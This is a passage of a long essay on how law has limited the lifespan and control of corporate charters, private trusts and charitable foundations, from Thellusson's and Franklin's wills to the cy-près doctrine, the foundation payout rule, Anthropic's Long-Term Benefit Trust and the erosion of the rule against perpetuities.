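If a legislature can amend a charter at any time, any election can also put the charter at risk. According to Econlib's *Bank Controversies*, Pennsylvania repealed the Bank of North America's charter in 1785 after control of the legislature changed parties, and renewed it in 1787 after control changed again. A fixed term at least lets investors expect the rules to stay the same for some years, unless the state has reserved a power to change them sooner.

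### Perpetual unless the founders say otherwise

By the end of the century Delaware had abandoned its 20-year limit. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law* (1899) gave each corporation the lifespan stated in its certificate, "and when no period is limited, it shall be perpetual". The legislature kept its reserved power, though. The same act allowed it to amend or repeal the law at its pleasure, and made every amendment part of the charter of each company formed under it.

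Delaware was competing with New Jersey, whose permissive law had attracted many of the country's largest companies and brought it large revenues from fees and taxes. Delaware's lawmakers copied much of that law and charged less. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies began to incorporate in Delaware instead. States later competed for trusts in a similar way.

This competition made it hard for any one state to insist on short terms. Delaware's act let its corporations do business in other states and abroad, so a company that disliked a 20-year limit at home could incorporate in Delaware and keep its factory where it was. Its home state would lose the fees without gaining much control.

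Congress took longer to drop the limit for national banks, which were privately owned and first chartered in 1863. Each bank had a term of about 20 years. An 1882 act let a bank extend its term by another 20 years if shareholders with two-thirds of the stock agreed and the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, approved after examining the bank. Congress allowed a further extension in 1902. Renewal now required an inspection of the bank's soundness, but not a vote in Congress or a new bargain over the bank's privileges.

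In 1922 Congress lengthened the term of national bank charters to 99 years, and in 1927 the McFadden Act removed the limit. One reason was that national banks had gained the power to act as trustees. A bank with eight years left on its charter was an awkward choice for a family that wanted a trust managed for several decades, and state trust companies with perpetual charters were competing for the same customers.

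### What perpetual life was good for

A company near the end of its term has little reason to invest for the long run. Suppose a mill with a 20-year charter can dig a water channel for $10,000. The channel would save $1,000 a year and have no resale value. If the mill digs it with 18 years left, it comes out $8,000 ahead, before interest. If it digs with only eight years left, it loses $2,000. The problem is smaller for machinery that the owners could sell when the company closed than for canals, tunnels and railway embankments.

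Lenders had a similar worry, because someone who lends for 30 years wants the borrower to exist in year 30, or at least wants to know who will owe the money after it closes. Wright regards the ability to raise large, long-term pools of capital as the greatest benefit of incorporation, and lists perpetual succession among the sources of that ability. Still, America became the world leader in forming corporations in the decades when fixed terms were common. Fixed terms may have made long investments more expensive, but they did not prevent them.

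The argument from corruption most needs to be considered apart from the arguments it usually accompanies, because general incorporation and perpetual life had different effects. Cohn (2010), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters*, argues that the states worst hit by the financial crisis of the late 1830s adopted general laws under pressure to end corrupt chartering, and that others followed because they feared losing businesses. Once anyone could file a certificate, legislators had fewer favours to sell, whether the certificate lasted for 20 years or for ever. Perpetual life mainly helped companies that still had special charters, because they no longer had to buy a renewal as Child had done.

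Even general incorporation laws may have been less necessary than this account suggests. Hilt found that states that still had no such law in 1860 had granted more than twice as many business charters per person by 1840 as the other states. Where almost every applicant got a charter, there was probably little reason to pay a bribe.

Schwartz argues in *Finite Ventures* (2025) that perpetual life also hurts investors, because managers who never have to return the money have more opportunity to waste it or spend it on themselves. Private equity funds, which buy companies and later sell them, therefore usually last ten years. Managers who want to raise another fund must show what they did with the last one. In a fixed-term corporation, managers usually cannot extend the term without a shareholder vote.

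Such a limit protects investors but does much less for customers, neighbours or taxpayers, who have no vote. Schwartz describes a 1973 proposal by the Australian writer Shann Turnbull that was closer to the old public bargain. Shareholders' rights in a company would pass gradually to a public trustee, who would hold a majority of them after 25 years and all of them after 50. The company could carry on, but its founders' heirs and later investors would no longer control it.

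## What stops a permanent fund from growing or lasting without limit?

A company with a perpetual charter does not usually keep all its profits, because its shareholders want dividends. But a trust can go for decades with nobody entitled to its income, so each year's income becomes capital and earns more income the next year. Such accumulation alarmed the British Parliament in the 1790s, when a rich merchant's will seemed likely to produce the largest private fortune in the country. In the twentieth century, the US Congress had to decide the related questions of how long charitable foundations should keep their tax exemptions and how much they should spend.

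### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson died in 1797 worth about £800,000. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), his will gave his widow more than £2,000 a year, each daughter £12,000 and each son £7,600. He put the rest, about £600,000, into a trust. That was more than the £500,000 the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790.

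The trustees had to save all the income and buy land with it until all nine of the sons, grandsons and later male descendants who were alive or in the womb at Thellusson's death had died. They would then split the fund into three and give one share to the eldest male descendant of each of Thellusson's three sons. Nobody alive in 1797 could receive any of the accumulated money. The delay was within the perpetuity period, and therefore lawful, because it depended on the lives of people already in existence.

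The report of the first court case predicted that the fund would exceed £19 million at 5 per cent compound interest if the last of the nine lived another 70 years. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) notes other forecasts of up to £38.4 million.

The family sued within nine months. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but ruled in 1799 that it broke no existing rule, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. By then Loughborough had taken a bill through Parliament to stop anyone from copying the will. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act 1800, which did not affect Thellusson's own trust.

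One supporter, Lord Hawkesbury, feared that a single person might own enough to endanger the state. Others thought such wills cruel to the living. A Scottish court had acted on that second objection in 1752, when it struck down the settlements of a landowner named M'Culloch. They would have diverted most of his rents for 60 years after he and his wife died, mainly to buy land for later heirs. The judges complained that his living heirs would "in the mean time starve".

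The 1800 Act let a settlor order the saving of income for only one of four periods:

- the settlor's own life;
- 21 years from the settlor's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb when the settlor died;
- the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income as an adult.

Suppose Anna's will had told David to save the farm's profits for 60 years from her death in 2026. Under the Act, he could have saved them for only 21 years, until 2047, and would then have had to pay any later profits to whoever was next entitled. The money already saved could have stayed in the trust, because the Act limited how long a fund could grow by saving, not how long it could last.

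Several American states passed similar laws, and New York's was stricter. A Pennsylvania judge warned in 1849 that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state".

Thellusson's trust hardly grew in some sixty years of saving. The last of the nine died in 1856, and by 1859 the fund held little more than £500,000, according to a history that the Scottish Law Commission quotes. Jotwell's review of Friedman says that the fund ended slightly above its starting value.

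People have usually blamed the lawyers for the shortfall. The litigation lasted about as long as the trust, produced more than 950 court orders and cost an estimated £150,000. But the forecast was also far too optimistic. Lord Brougham, then Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, or about 3.3 per cent of its £600,000 value. At that rate, reinvesting the income for 59 years would have produced about £4 million, roughly a fifth of the £19 million forecast.

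Legal costs explain only part of the remaining gap, since £2,500 a year, plus the interest that money would have earned, comes to less than £500,000. Brougham also said that the estate's income had risen to only about £22,000 after more than thirty years, so most of the income had evidently never become productive capital.

### Franklin's two-hundred-year loans

Benjamin Franklin set up a more public-spirited accumulation shortly before he died in 1790. In a *Codicil to his Will*, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city would lend the money at 5 per cent to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there. Each borrower could have up to £60 and had to repay a tenth of the loan every year, and the managers would lend the repayments out again.

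Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, growing it to £4,061,000. The city would receive £1,061,000 of this and the state the rest. Franklin wrote that he did not presume to carry his views any further.

Boston made its first loan in May 1791 and its last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886, by which time few young men were serving formal apprenticeships. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 and lost, but the suit delayed the payment for public works. A dispute over who should manage the fund then kept the money with the city treasurer for years. The money eventually paid for a technical school, which opened in 1908, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a catalogue from the city's archives.

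Massachusetts politicians twice tried to choose who would get the money before the second century was over. In 1958 the legislature voted to end the trust and give the money to the technical school, partly because it wanted more technicians for the scientific race with the Soviet Union. Two years later the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, refused to end the trust, although nobody was making the loans any more. It held that Franklin had also wanted to give money to the city and state after 200 years, and that this purpose still made sense. A later bill would have let the trust run until 1991 but promised the money to Boston University in advance. It failed in 1978, when the court advised that it would be unconstitutional. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the court confirmed that the trust had ended on 30 June 1991, with about $4.65 million in it.

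Philadelphia's fund did worse, reaching $172,350 by 1907, less than a quarter of Franklin's forecast, and about $2 million by 1990, according to *The Last Page*. The city first planned to spend its share of about $520,000 on promoting tourism, but after complaints a panel recommended spending it on training young people in trades and applied science. Yenawine (1995) calculates in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* that the two funds together were worth $6.5 million in 1991, against a forecast of $36 million.

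### Why the forecasts failed

Small differences in the rate of return lead to very large differences in a fund's value over two centuries. The table shows what £1 becomes if nobody spends any of the income.

| Return each year | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £19 | £369 |
| 4% | £51 | £2,551 |
| 5% | £132 | £17,293 |

At 4 per cent a year, money grows about 2,550-fold in 200 years. But if a manager charges one percentage point a year, the return falls to 3 per cent and the final sum is about six-sevenths smaller.

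Boston's fund shows the same effect. It started with £1,000, or $4,444, and held about $391,000 after a century, a growth rate of about 4.6 per cent a year. If its managers then kept invested the share Franklin specified, the fund began its second century with roughly $100,000 and earned about 4 per cent a year until 1991. Franklin had assumed 5 per cent throughout. The fund's growth rate was never far below that, but it finished with about a quarter of the $18 million he had forecast. Inflation had also greatly reduced what a dollar could buy.

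The managers' choices mattered too. Yenawine found that neither city kept the whole fund lent out to individuals. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, points out that Boston's fund grew 75 per cent in the 1950s, while the private Schoellkopf Fund, which had fewer investment restrictions and no elected officials among its managers, grew 285 per cent. This compares only two funds over one decade, when share prices were rising quickly, so it is weak evidence that public management was at fault. Boston's fund still grew nearly 6 per cent a year, more than Franklin had assumed.

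Sitkoff thinks history has shown that the fear of accumulation was misplaced. He argues that a trust can amass a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperforms all other investments, which is almost impossible, and that trustees' fees and court supervision limit its growth further. But he overlooks that most owners spend part of what their investments earn, so a fund that earns the same return and spends nothing will gradually own a larger share of total wealth.

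The historical record is also a poor test of what a well-run fund could do. For most of the period, the law in England and several American states stopped private settlors from copying Thellusson. As Sitkoff notes, trust law also pushed trustees towards mortgages and bonds. Modern trustees can hold shares.

In many American states, settlors can now accumulate income for as long as the perpetuity period allows, and Sitkoff says that Thellusson's will would be valid there. Charities in America are exempt from the rule against accumulations, so a scheme's validity can depend on whether it counts as charitable. In 2004 a Texas court considered a will that ordered trustees to save income for 346 years and then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. The court ruled that this purpose was not charitable, and the gift failed.

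### A time limit for foundations

By 1900 some industrialists were rich enough to endow charities on a scale that Franklin could only forecast. In 1910 John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, asked Congress for a federal charter for a foundation to promote the welfare of the whole country, according to the History News Network. Many in Congress were suspicious. The negotiations lasted three years and changed the plan substantially, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Beyond Charity*. Rockefeller's representatives even accepted a 100-year limit on the foundation's existence.

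Rockefeller then gave up on Congress and obtained a charter from New York State in 1913. The Rockefeller Foundation published *Beyond Charity* for its centenary in 2013, the year a 100-year federal charter would have expired.

A House committee recommended in 1954 that foundations lose their tax benefits after 25 years, and Representative Wright Patman, who investigated foundations in the 1960s, proposed the same limit. The Treasury rejected a time limit in a 1965 report because it thought foundations were useful for trying out ideas that government had not yet tested.

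Hearings in 1969 badly damaged the foundations. *Foundational Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) describes how Patman mocked one foundation for supporting research on medieval tombstones in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Ford Foundation had to explain grants of $131,000 to eight former aides of the murdered senator Robert Kennedy. John D. Rockefeller III, grandson of the Rockefeller Foundation's founder, said his charitable gifts had freed him from income tax since 1961, though he had chosen to pay some.

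In the Senate Finance Committee, Albert Gore Sr., a Tennessee Democrat, then proposed limiting a foundation's tax exemption to 25 years. The committee compromised on 40 years by a vote of 9 to 8. It reasoned, much as Hawkesbury had in 1800, that a foundation with a permanent exemption might grow until it had too much influence over the economy and the government. Fishman notes that the committee had no evidence of this.

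The limit applied to the tax exemption, so it would not have forced a foundation to close. After 40 years, a foundation could have given its assets to public charities, become one itself by attracting enough outside support, or kept operating and paid tax. The founder's instructions could have remained in force for as long as the foundation could afford the tax.

The full Senate voted 69 to 18 to remove the limit, according to the Capital Research Center's *Some Past Proposed Specific Time Limits on Tax Benefits for Private Foundations* (2024). Walter Mondale, a liberal Democrat, had proposed removing it. Gore could not understand why his allies were defending perpetual control of wealth as a liberal cause. But many civil rights groups relied on foundation money, and they already saw other parts of the bill as an attack on foundations that had helped Black voters register.

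President Nixon signed the rest of the bill in December 1969. In most cases, it barred a foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, which made it harder for founders to use a charity to keep control of the family business. It also required foundations to spend a minimum amount each year. Until then, the law had forbidden only "unreasonable" accumulation, a test Congress thought too subjective.

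### The 5 per cent rule

Congress first set the minimum payout at 6 per cent of a foundation's assets, and lowered it to 5 per cent in 1976. *Perpetuity or Bust*, Mintz and Hagle's guide for foundation boards, describes the rate as a political compromise. The rate was also meant to let a cautiously invested foundation make its payments and keep its real value for ever.

The rule applies to the average value of a foundation's investments over the year. It excludes property the foundation uses directly for its charitable work, such as its offices. The foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the required amount, and can carry any excess forward for five years. If it pays out too little, it owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall, and a further 100 per cent if it still does not pay.

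Grants to charities count towards the 5 per cent, as do buildings and equipment for charitable use, loans or investments made mainly for a charitable purpose, and the reasonable costs of making grants. Investment managers' fees do not count.

Suppose a foundation starts the year with $100 million and earns 6 per cent after inflation. At the end of the year it has $106 million, pays out 5 per cent of that, or $5.3 million, and keeps $100.7 million. The legal calculation uses average values, but the difference is small. At this growth rate of 0.7 per cent a year, the fund doubles in about 99 years. By then it pays out more than $10 million a year in today's money, and its founder may have been dead for most of that time.

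The result depends heavily on the return. At 8 per cent after inflation, the fund would reach about $1.3 billion in a century. At 4 per cent, it would shrink to about $30 million. A payout rule can never use up a fund by itself, because the payment is a percentage of whatever remains. The rule slows growth, and it gives living people some of the benefit each year, which Thellusson's will did not. But it does not change the founder's choice of purposes or set a date on which that choice lapses.

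Many large funds are exempt from the 5 per cent rule. Congress left universities and community foundations free to decide how much of their endowments to spend, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Now or Forever* explains. Boston College's *Giving in Time* (2016) points out that the rule also leaves out donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when the money goes in but may not recommend grants until much later. A foundation can usually meet its 5 per cent requirement by paying into one of these accounts, where the money may sit untouched.

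The rule's effect on foundations' generosity is less clear. Mintz and Hagle cite a 2001 Harvard paper which found that the minimum had held giving down, presumably because boards treated it as a target. They also cite a 2025 report which found that only a quarter of family foundations gave at the minimum rate. Most family foundations therefore probably do not treat 5 per cent as a ceiling now, although they may still budget with that figure in mind.

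### Founders who choose a closing date

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought a foundation should not last forever. He argued that later generations would be rich enough to meet their own needs and would understand them better than he could. He also thought trustees who had to preserve their capital would become timid and bureaucratic. In 1928 he told the trustees of the Julius Rosenwald Fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. It had helped build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South.

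Chuck Feeney, who co-founded a chain of duty-free shops, did not originally plan to close his foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies. In 2002 its board decided to spend the whole endowment during his lifetime. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion.

The Gates Foundation had planned to close 20 years after both Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates had died. In May 2025 Bill Gates brought the date forward to 2045, when he would be 90, and said the foundation would spend about $200 billion before then.

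Rosenwald's reasons still persuade donors. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Setting a Time Horizon* (2017) reports that the founder of the Beldon Fund, an environmental foundation, decided in 1998 to spend all of the fund's money. He was in his late sixties and wanted to see results. He also expected new donors to inherit great wealth, and he thought environmental damage needed urgent action.

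About 70 per cent of American foundations are still perpetual, according to figures collected by Mintz and Hagle. The share of family foundations that are spending down rose from 9 to 13 per cent in about five years, and another 28 per cent or so are considering it. A 2020 study found that almost half of newly formed foundations planned to close, compared with a fifth a decade earlier. But a new foundation can easily abandon a plan to close in 2050.

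The evidence on how permanent and limited-life foundations differ in practice comes mainly from interviews and case studies. A foundation that plans to close can make very large grants early. The Aaron Diamond Foundation, which had a limited life, put $25 million into an AIDS laboratory that went on to make important discoveries. Its director said that if it had given at a more usual rate of about $7 million a year, it would have spent years looking for partners first. But in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Life Spans*, one donor describes seeing foundations make poor grants because they were running out of time.

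These cases cannot show whether permanent or limited-life foundations do more good per dollar, because founders who choose to close their foundations probably differ from other founders in other ways. Some of the research also had a sponsor with a stake in the findings. The Atlantic Philanthropies paid for a 2009 study of limited-life foundations by Ostrower of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington.

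A founder who sets a closing date may still want control. One of the donors Ostrower interviewed had started a foundation "in order to do what I wanted" and arranged for it to end 25 years after his death. Some donors choose a date because they fear later trustees will drift from their purposes. They give up control in the distant future to keep more of it while people who knew them are still in charge.

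### The defence of permanent endowments

The simplest argument for a permanent fund is that it can give away far more in total. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* (2023) points out that Henry and Edsel Ford left their foundation the equivalent of about $4 billion. It has since made grants worth more than $50 billion in today's money and still has about $16 billion.

Mintz and Hagle cite a simulation of foundation spending that used market returns from 1950 onwards. After about 19 years, the simulated foundation paying out 5 per cent was giving more each year than the one paying out 6 per cent, because it had kept more capital.

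But a total counts grants made decades apart as equally valuable. Money spent on a vaccine in 1950 may save more lives than several times as much spent in 2020, and the people it saves can create wealth. For some problems later money is worth more, because researchers have learned what works or because the problem is new. The Ford figures show that spending slowly can increase total grants when markets do well, but not that $4 billion spent in the first decade would have achieved less.

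Defenders also argue that future problems may be worse than today's, that there are too few capable charities to absorb all the money at once, and that society benefits from foundations with different time horizons. The last argument seems the strongest, but it supports making only some foundations permanent, and it is hard to see why most should be.

Charles Rounds, a law professor who represented the Franklin Foundation in the 1993 case, disputes that a permanent endowment sits idle. In the Philanthropy Roundtable's *You Can’t Take It With You*, he says that endowments hold shares, bonds and bank deposits, which finance businesses and home loans. That is true, but the money would finance much the same things if somebody else owned it. He also argues that some donors have good reasons to set a closing date, but that the state should not force them to.

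After the donor dies, though, trustees usually decide whether to close the fund, and they may find closing easier to support in principle than to carry out. When the Rockefeller Foundation polled its board in 1946, a majority favoured closing within 25 years. The trustees never settled the question, and the foundation is still open.

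## Can the living change old instructions instead of ending them?

The Rockefeller Foundation's purpose was so broad that its trustees could change what it did without closing it. Many founders leave narrower instructions, and a fund with no end date can then stay useful only if someone has the power to change them. American legislatures kept this power over companies by reserving the right to amend their charters. For charitable gifts and family trusts, the power belongs mainly to judges.

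### When a charity's purpose fails

A judge can change the purpose of a charitable gift under a doctrine called cy-près, short for a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Suppose Anna also left £1 million to develop a vaccine against tuberculosis in cattle, and scientists succeed in 2040 with half the money unspent. Under the traditional test, which Lopez (2009), in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, sets out, a court would ask four questions:

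1. Is the trust charitable? Medical research of this kind benefits the public, so it probably is.
2. Has the purpose become impossible, impracticable or unlawful? The vaccine now exists, so nobody can carry out the original purpose any further.
3. Did Anna have a "general charitable intent"? She did if she wanted to improve animal health and chose the vaccine as a way of doing so.
4. Which new purpose comes closest to hers? Research on another cattle disease would be closer than a scholarship for poets.

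If the answer to the third question is no, the trust fails and the money returns to Anna's estate, where Ben may be entitled to it. *Beyond Donor Intent* points out that trust documents rarely address the question directly, and that relatives can contest it because they stand to receive the money. Ben therefore has a reason to argue that his mother cared only about this one vaccine.

Judges can answer the third question differently in similar cases. Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* describes two gifts that were for white people only. One was a park in Macon, Georgia. The Georgia courts held that the restriction could not remain, but also found that the donor had no wider charitable intent, so the land went to the donor's heirs. The other was a gift to a Maryland nursing home. The donor had named a second charity to receive the money if the first gift failed, but Maryland's highest court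 struck out the restriction and let the home keep the gift.

### The presumption in the Uniform Trust Code

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states published in 2000, makes cy-près easier to use. It presumes that the donor had a general charitable intent, and it adds a fourth kind of failure, a purpose that has become "wasteful". The new purpose must be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes, but need not be as close as possible to the original. In Vermont's version, printed in Justia's *§ 413 Cy pres* (2019), a trustee, any interested person or the state's attorney general may apply for cy-près.

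Lawyers disagree about how strong the presumption is. Lopez writes that an opponent can rebut it, but Hirsch's Jotwell review of Friedman describes it as rebuttable for 21 years and conclusive after that. The Vermont text provides that when a charitable purpose fails, the property does not go back to the settlor or the settlor's heirs, and it does not mention general intent.

The part of the section reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 413. Cy pres* includes an exception for trusts whose own terms send the property to someone other than a charity. Such a clause prevails only if the property returns to a settlor who is still alive, or if the trust is less than 21 years old. If Anna's will had promised Ben any leftover vaccine money, he would get it in 2040 but not in 2050. The Maine Legislature chose 50 years instead of 21. The West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-4-413. Cy pres* requires courts to apply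 cy-près whether the donor's intent was general or specific.

Lopez thinks the code favours the public interest too much and would instead presume that the donor cared only about the purpose named. Courts would then refuse more applications, but Lopez expects less litigation. Since most donors leave no evidence either way, any presumption is partly a guess. The code's presumption at least keeps the money in charity. A donor who wants it to go back to the family can say so, although that instruction will eventually lapse.

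### A better use is not enough

Two well-known American disputes show which changes judges will allow. Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left oil shares worth about $10 million to the San Francisco Foundation, to help the needy and support other good causes in the county. A takeover of the oil company raised the shares' value to more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, so in 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. Marin's officials and the state's attorney general opposed the change.

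The court refused the change in 1986. Marin still had needs the money could meet, and the judge thought cy-près did not allow a change merely because the money would do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took it over.

Albert Barnes kept one of the world's great collections of modern paintings in a gallery at Merion, outside Philadelphia. Barnes, who died in 1951, had ordered that every picture stay exactly where it hung after his death. Half a century later his foundation was running out of money, and wealthy donors offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved into the city. A Pennsylvania judge allowed the move in 2004. The new gallery opened in 2012, with the pictures arranged as Barnes had left them.

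The judge in the Barnes case relied on a related doctrine, equitable deviation, which lets courts change how trustees run a charity but not its purpose. It does not require proof of general charitable intent. Lopez notes that courts have struggled to tell the two doctrines apart. The Barnes case shows the difficulty, because the building at Merion could be seen as only a way of teaching people about art or as part of what Barnes wanted to give them. Critics also thought the foundation could have raised money without moving.

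In both cases the judges asked whether the gift could still work on its original terms, and they didn't have to find the use that would help the most people. A court may therefore have no grounds to change a fund that is succeeding. The code's "wasteful" test might help with a fund like Buck's, since Gary suggests it could cover an endowment whose income has grown far beyond what its programme needs. But a county can nearly always find something else to spend money on, so Buck's fund might not meet that test.

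### Changing a family trust

Courts do not use cy-près on private trusts, so Ben and Clara would need another way to remove the dairy clause. The simplest is for everyone with an interest to agree. In England, adult beneficiaries who own the whole fund between them can end a trust whatever the settlor wanted. A 1958 statute also lets a court consent on behalf of children and people not yet born. Once Clara turns 21 in 2057, she and Ben could end the trust and sell the cows.

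Most American courts give the settlor more protection. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son asked for the rest early, and the Massachusetts court refused. Under the resulting rule, as Dukeminier and Krier explain, beneficiaries cannot end a trust early, even unanimously, if doing so would defeat a "material purpose" of the settlor. Judges usually find such a purpose where a trust shields beneficiaries from creditors, lets the trustee decide how much they need, or delays payment until a certain age. If a judge thought that keeping a dairy farm was a material purpose of Anna's trust, Ben and Clara would have to keep the farm, even though nobody else had any claim to the land.

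The family could also argue that circumstances have changed. Under the traditional American rule, a court may let trustees depart from a term if, because of circumstances the settlor did not know about or anticipate, following it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. If milk became unsaleable and the farm could no longer pay Ben anything, David could probably get permission to grow wheat. If the dairy still made £40,000 a year and wheat would make £60,000, he could not, because an advantage to the beneficiaries is not enough.

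Dukeminier and Krier call this view outmoded, since most people create trusts to make their beneficiaries better off. Their reasoning seems right about Anna's profits but doubtful about her cows. A settlor who names a particular business may care about the business itself, and a court that always chose the more profitable option would ignore that wish. The question is how long her preference should outweigh Ben and Clara's. The rule against perpetuities used to force most trusts to end eventually, so a bad term did not last for ever even if no judge would change it.

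Trustees in many American states can also change a trust's terms by moving its assets into a new trust, which lawyers call decanting. The reasoning is that a trustee with discretion to give the capital to a beneficiary outright may also give it to another trustee for that person's benefit. Decanting often involves no court and is much quicker than a lawsuit, but it depends on how much discretion the settlor gave the trustee. David probably could not use it to rewrite the gift of the farm, because Anna left him no choice about who gets the land. Decanting also relies on the trustee's honesty, since someone who earns fees from a trust may prefer terms that make it last.

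### Does only the founder's name survive?

Friedman's view that only a founder's name survives in the long run depends on judges' willingness to find general charitable intent even where it is improbable, as when they remove racial restrictions from the gifts of committed segregationists. Hirsch adds in the Jotwell review that American states have also made the terms of private trusts easier to change, while letting the trusts last longer. He thinks the two developments are connected, because living people would not tolerate perpetual trusts that nobody could update.

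Some revisions have come late without doing much harm. Ott Law published a case in which a man named Kimbrough, who died in 1963, left money to a dental alumni fund at Washington University. The university discontinued the fund two years later and closed its dental school in 1991. Two great-great-nieces claimed the money, by then about $2.8 million. The court found that Kimbrough had a general charitable intent and directed the university to use the money to support two dental-related professorships instead. The delay did the charity little harm because other people were entitled to benefit from the trust until the last of them died in 2000.

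Other founders have controlled who could benefit from their money for decades after their deaths, much longer than Friedman's conclusion might suggest. Franklin's Boston trust ran for another 31 years after judges refused to end it in 1960, Paul Smith's College lost a $20 million gift because of its founder's terms, and Buck's money has stayed in Marin.

Friedman may well be right about what happens after several centuries, at least to instructions that become obsolete. The purpose of the Bridge House Estates has survived since 1282 because people still need bridges. But the theory does little to help someone who has to live under a bad instruction for sixty years before a court changes it. It also barely covers terms that are merely wasteful, which can last indefinitely if they cause too little trouble for anyone to pay for a lawsuit.

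### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a recent trust with no end date, has included ways to change it from the start. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, set it up to help the company balance profit against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a public sale of shares, the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Their special class of stock, Class T, pays them nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this class consists of a single share with no expiry date.

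The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. No individual has a permanent seat, but the trust could last as long as a monastery. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside lawyers on the project, described three ways to make important changes to it:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board;
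- a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees, and the majority needed would grow over time.

The lawyers called the last route a "failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay that drew on their account, presented the same power as a possible reason to doubt that the trust could restrain the company at all.

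By October 2026, outsiders found it hard to check who held this power. Three weeks before Anthropic's S-1 filing, the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the company's certificate of incorporation gave stockholders no way to override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

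The founders would vote through a single share of their own, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters put to stockholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained, for 90 days, in the company that holds it. Other employees receive stock that votes only on "certain limited matters", presumably including this one. The filing also provides for the Class T stock itself to end. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the stated aim, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

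So living people can apparently change the trust, but they are the people whose company it is supposed to check. This power protects Anthropic from trustees who cannot otherwise be removed, but it also lets insiders weaken the trust when it constrains them. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders could go to court to enforce the trust. They did not mention anyone who could do so on behalf of humanity, the intended beneficiary, the way the attorney general can for an American charity.

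### Who should hold the power to revise?

Giving the power to public officials has its own risks. Charles Rounds argues in his Philanthropy Roundtable review that courts and attorneys general, who are usually elected, act politically when they supervise charities. He suggests that a donor who fears their interference may do better to set a closing date for the fund. A closing date would remove the need to revise the instructions, but it would end funds that a small change could have kept useful.

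Rounds worries about officials who are too free of the donor's wishes. A reviser who is too close to whoever is in control is at least as great a problem, both for trusts and for AI systems designed to accept correction. Somebody alive must have the power to change the terms without the controller's permission. A judge who rewrites Anna's will has nothing to fear from her. If she were 150, still running the farm and able to dismiss the judge, her family's right to ask for a change would be of very little use.

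## Why have legal time limits weakened?

In 1985 only three American states, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota, let a private trust last forever. More than thirty now allow a trust to run for longer than 90 years, and several set no limit. Lawyers had complained about the rule against perpetuities for decades, and it had been reformed several times, but a change in federal tax law unrelated to control by the dead led much of the country to weaken or abolish it.

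### An exemption with no end date

Suppose Helen, a New Yorker, dies in 1980 and leaves $1 million in trust. Her daughter gets the income for life, then her grandson does, and then her great-grandchildren take the capital. The federal estate tax applies when Helen dies. It does not apply to the trust when her daughter or grandson dies, because each one's right to the income ends at death, leaving nothing to pass on. The tax does not apply again until the great-grandchildren die, perhaps a century after Helen.

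Congress closed this gap in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax. Under the new law, Helen's trust would owe tax when her daughter died and again when her grandson died, at the top estate tax rate, which was 47 per cent in 2005 and is 40 per cent now.

But Congress also gave each person an exemption, which was $1 million at first and is $15 million in 2026. If Helen puts no more than that into a trust, neither tax applies to the money or its growth until the trust ends. Congress set no date for the trust to end. When it passed an earlier version of the tax in 1976, it had noted that most states had a rule against perpetuities, and it left the length of trusts to the states.

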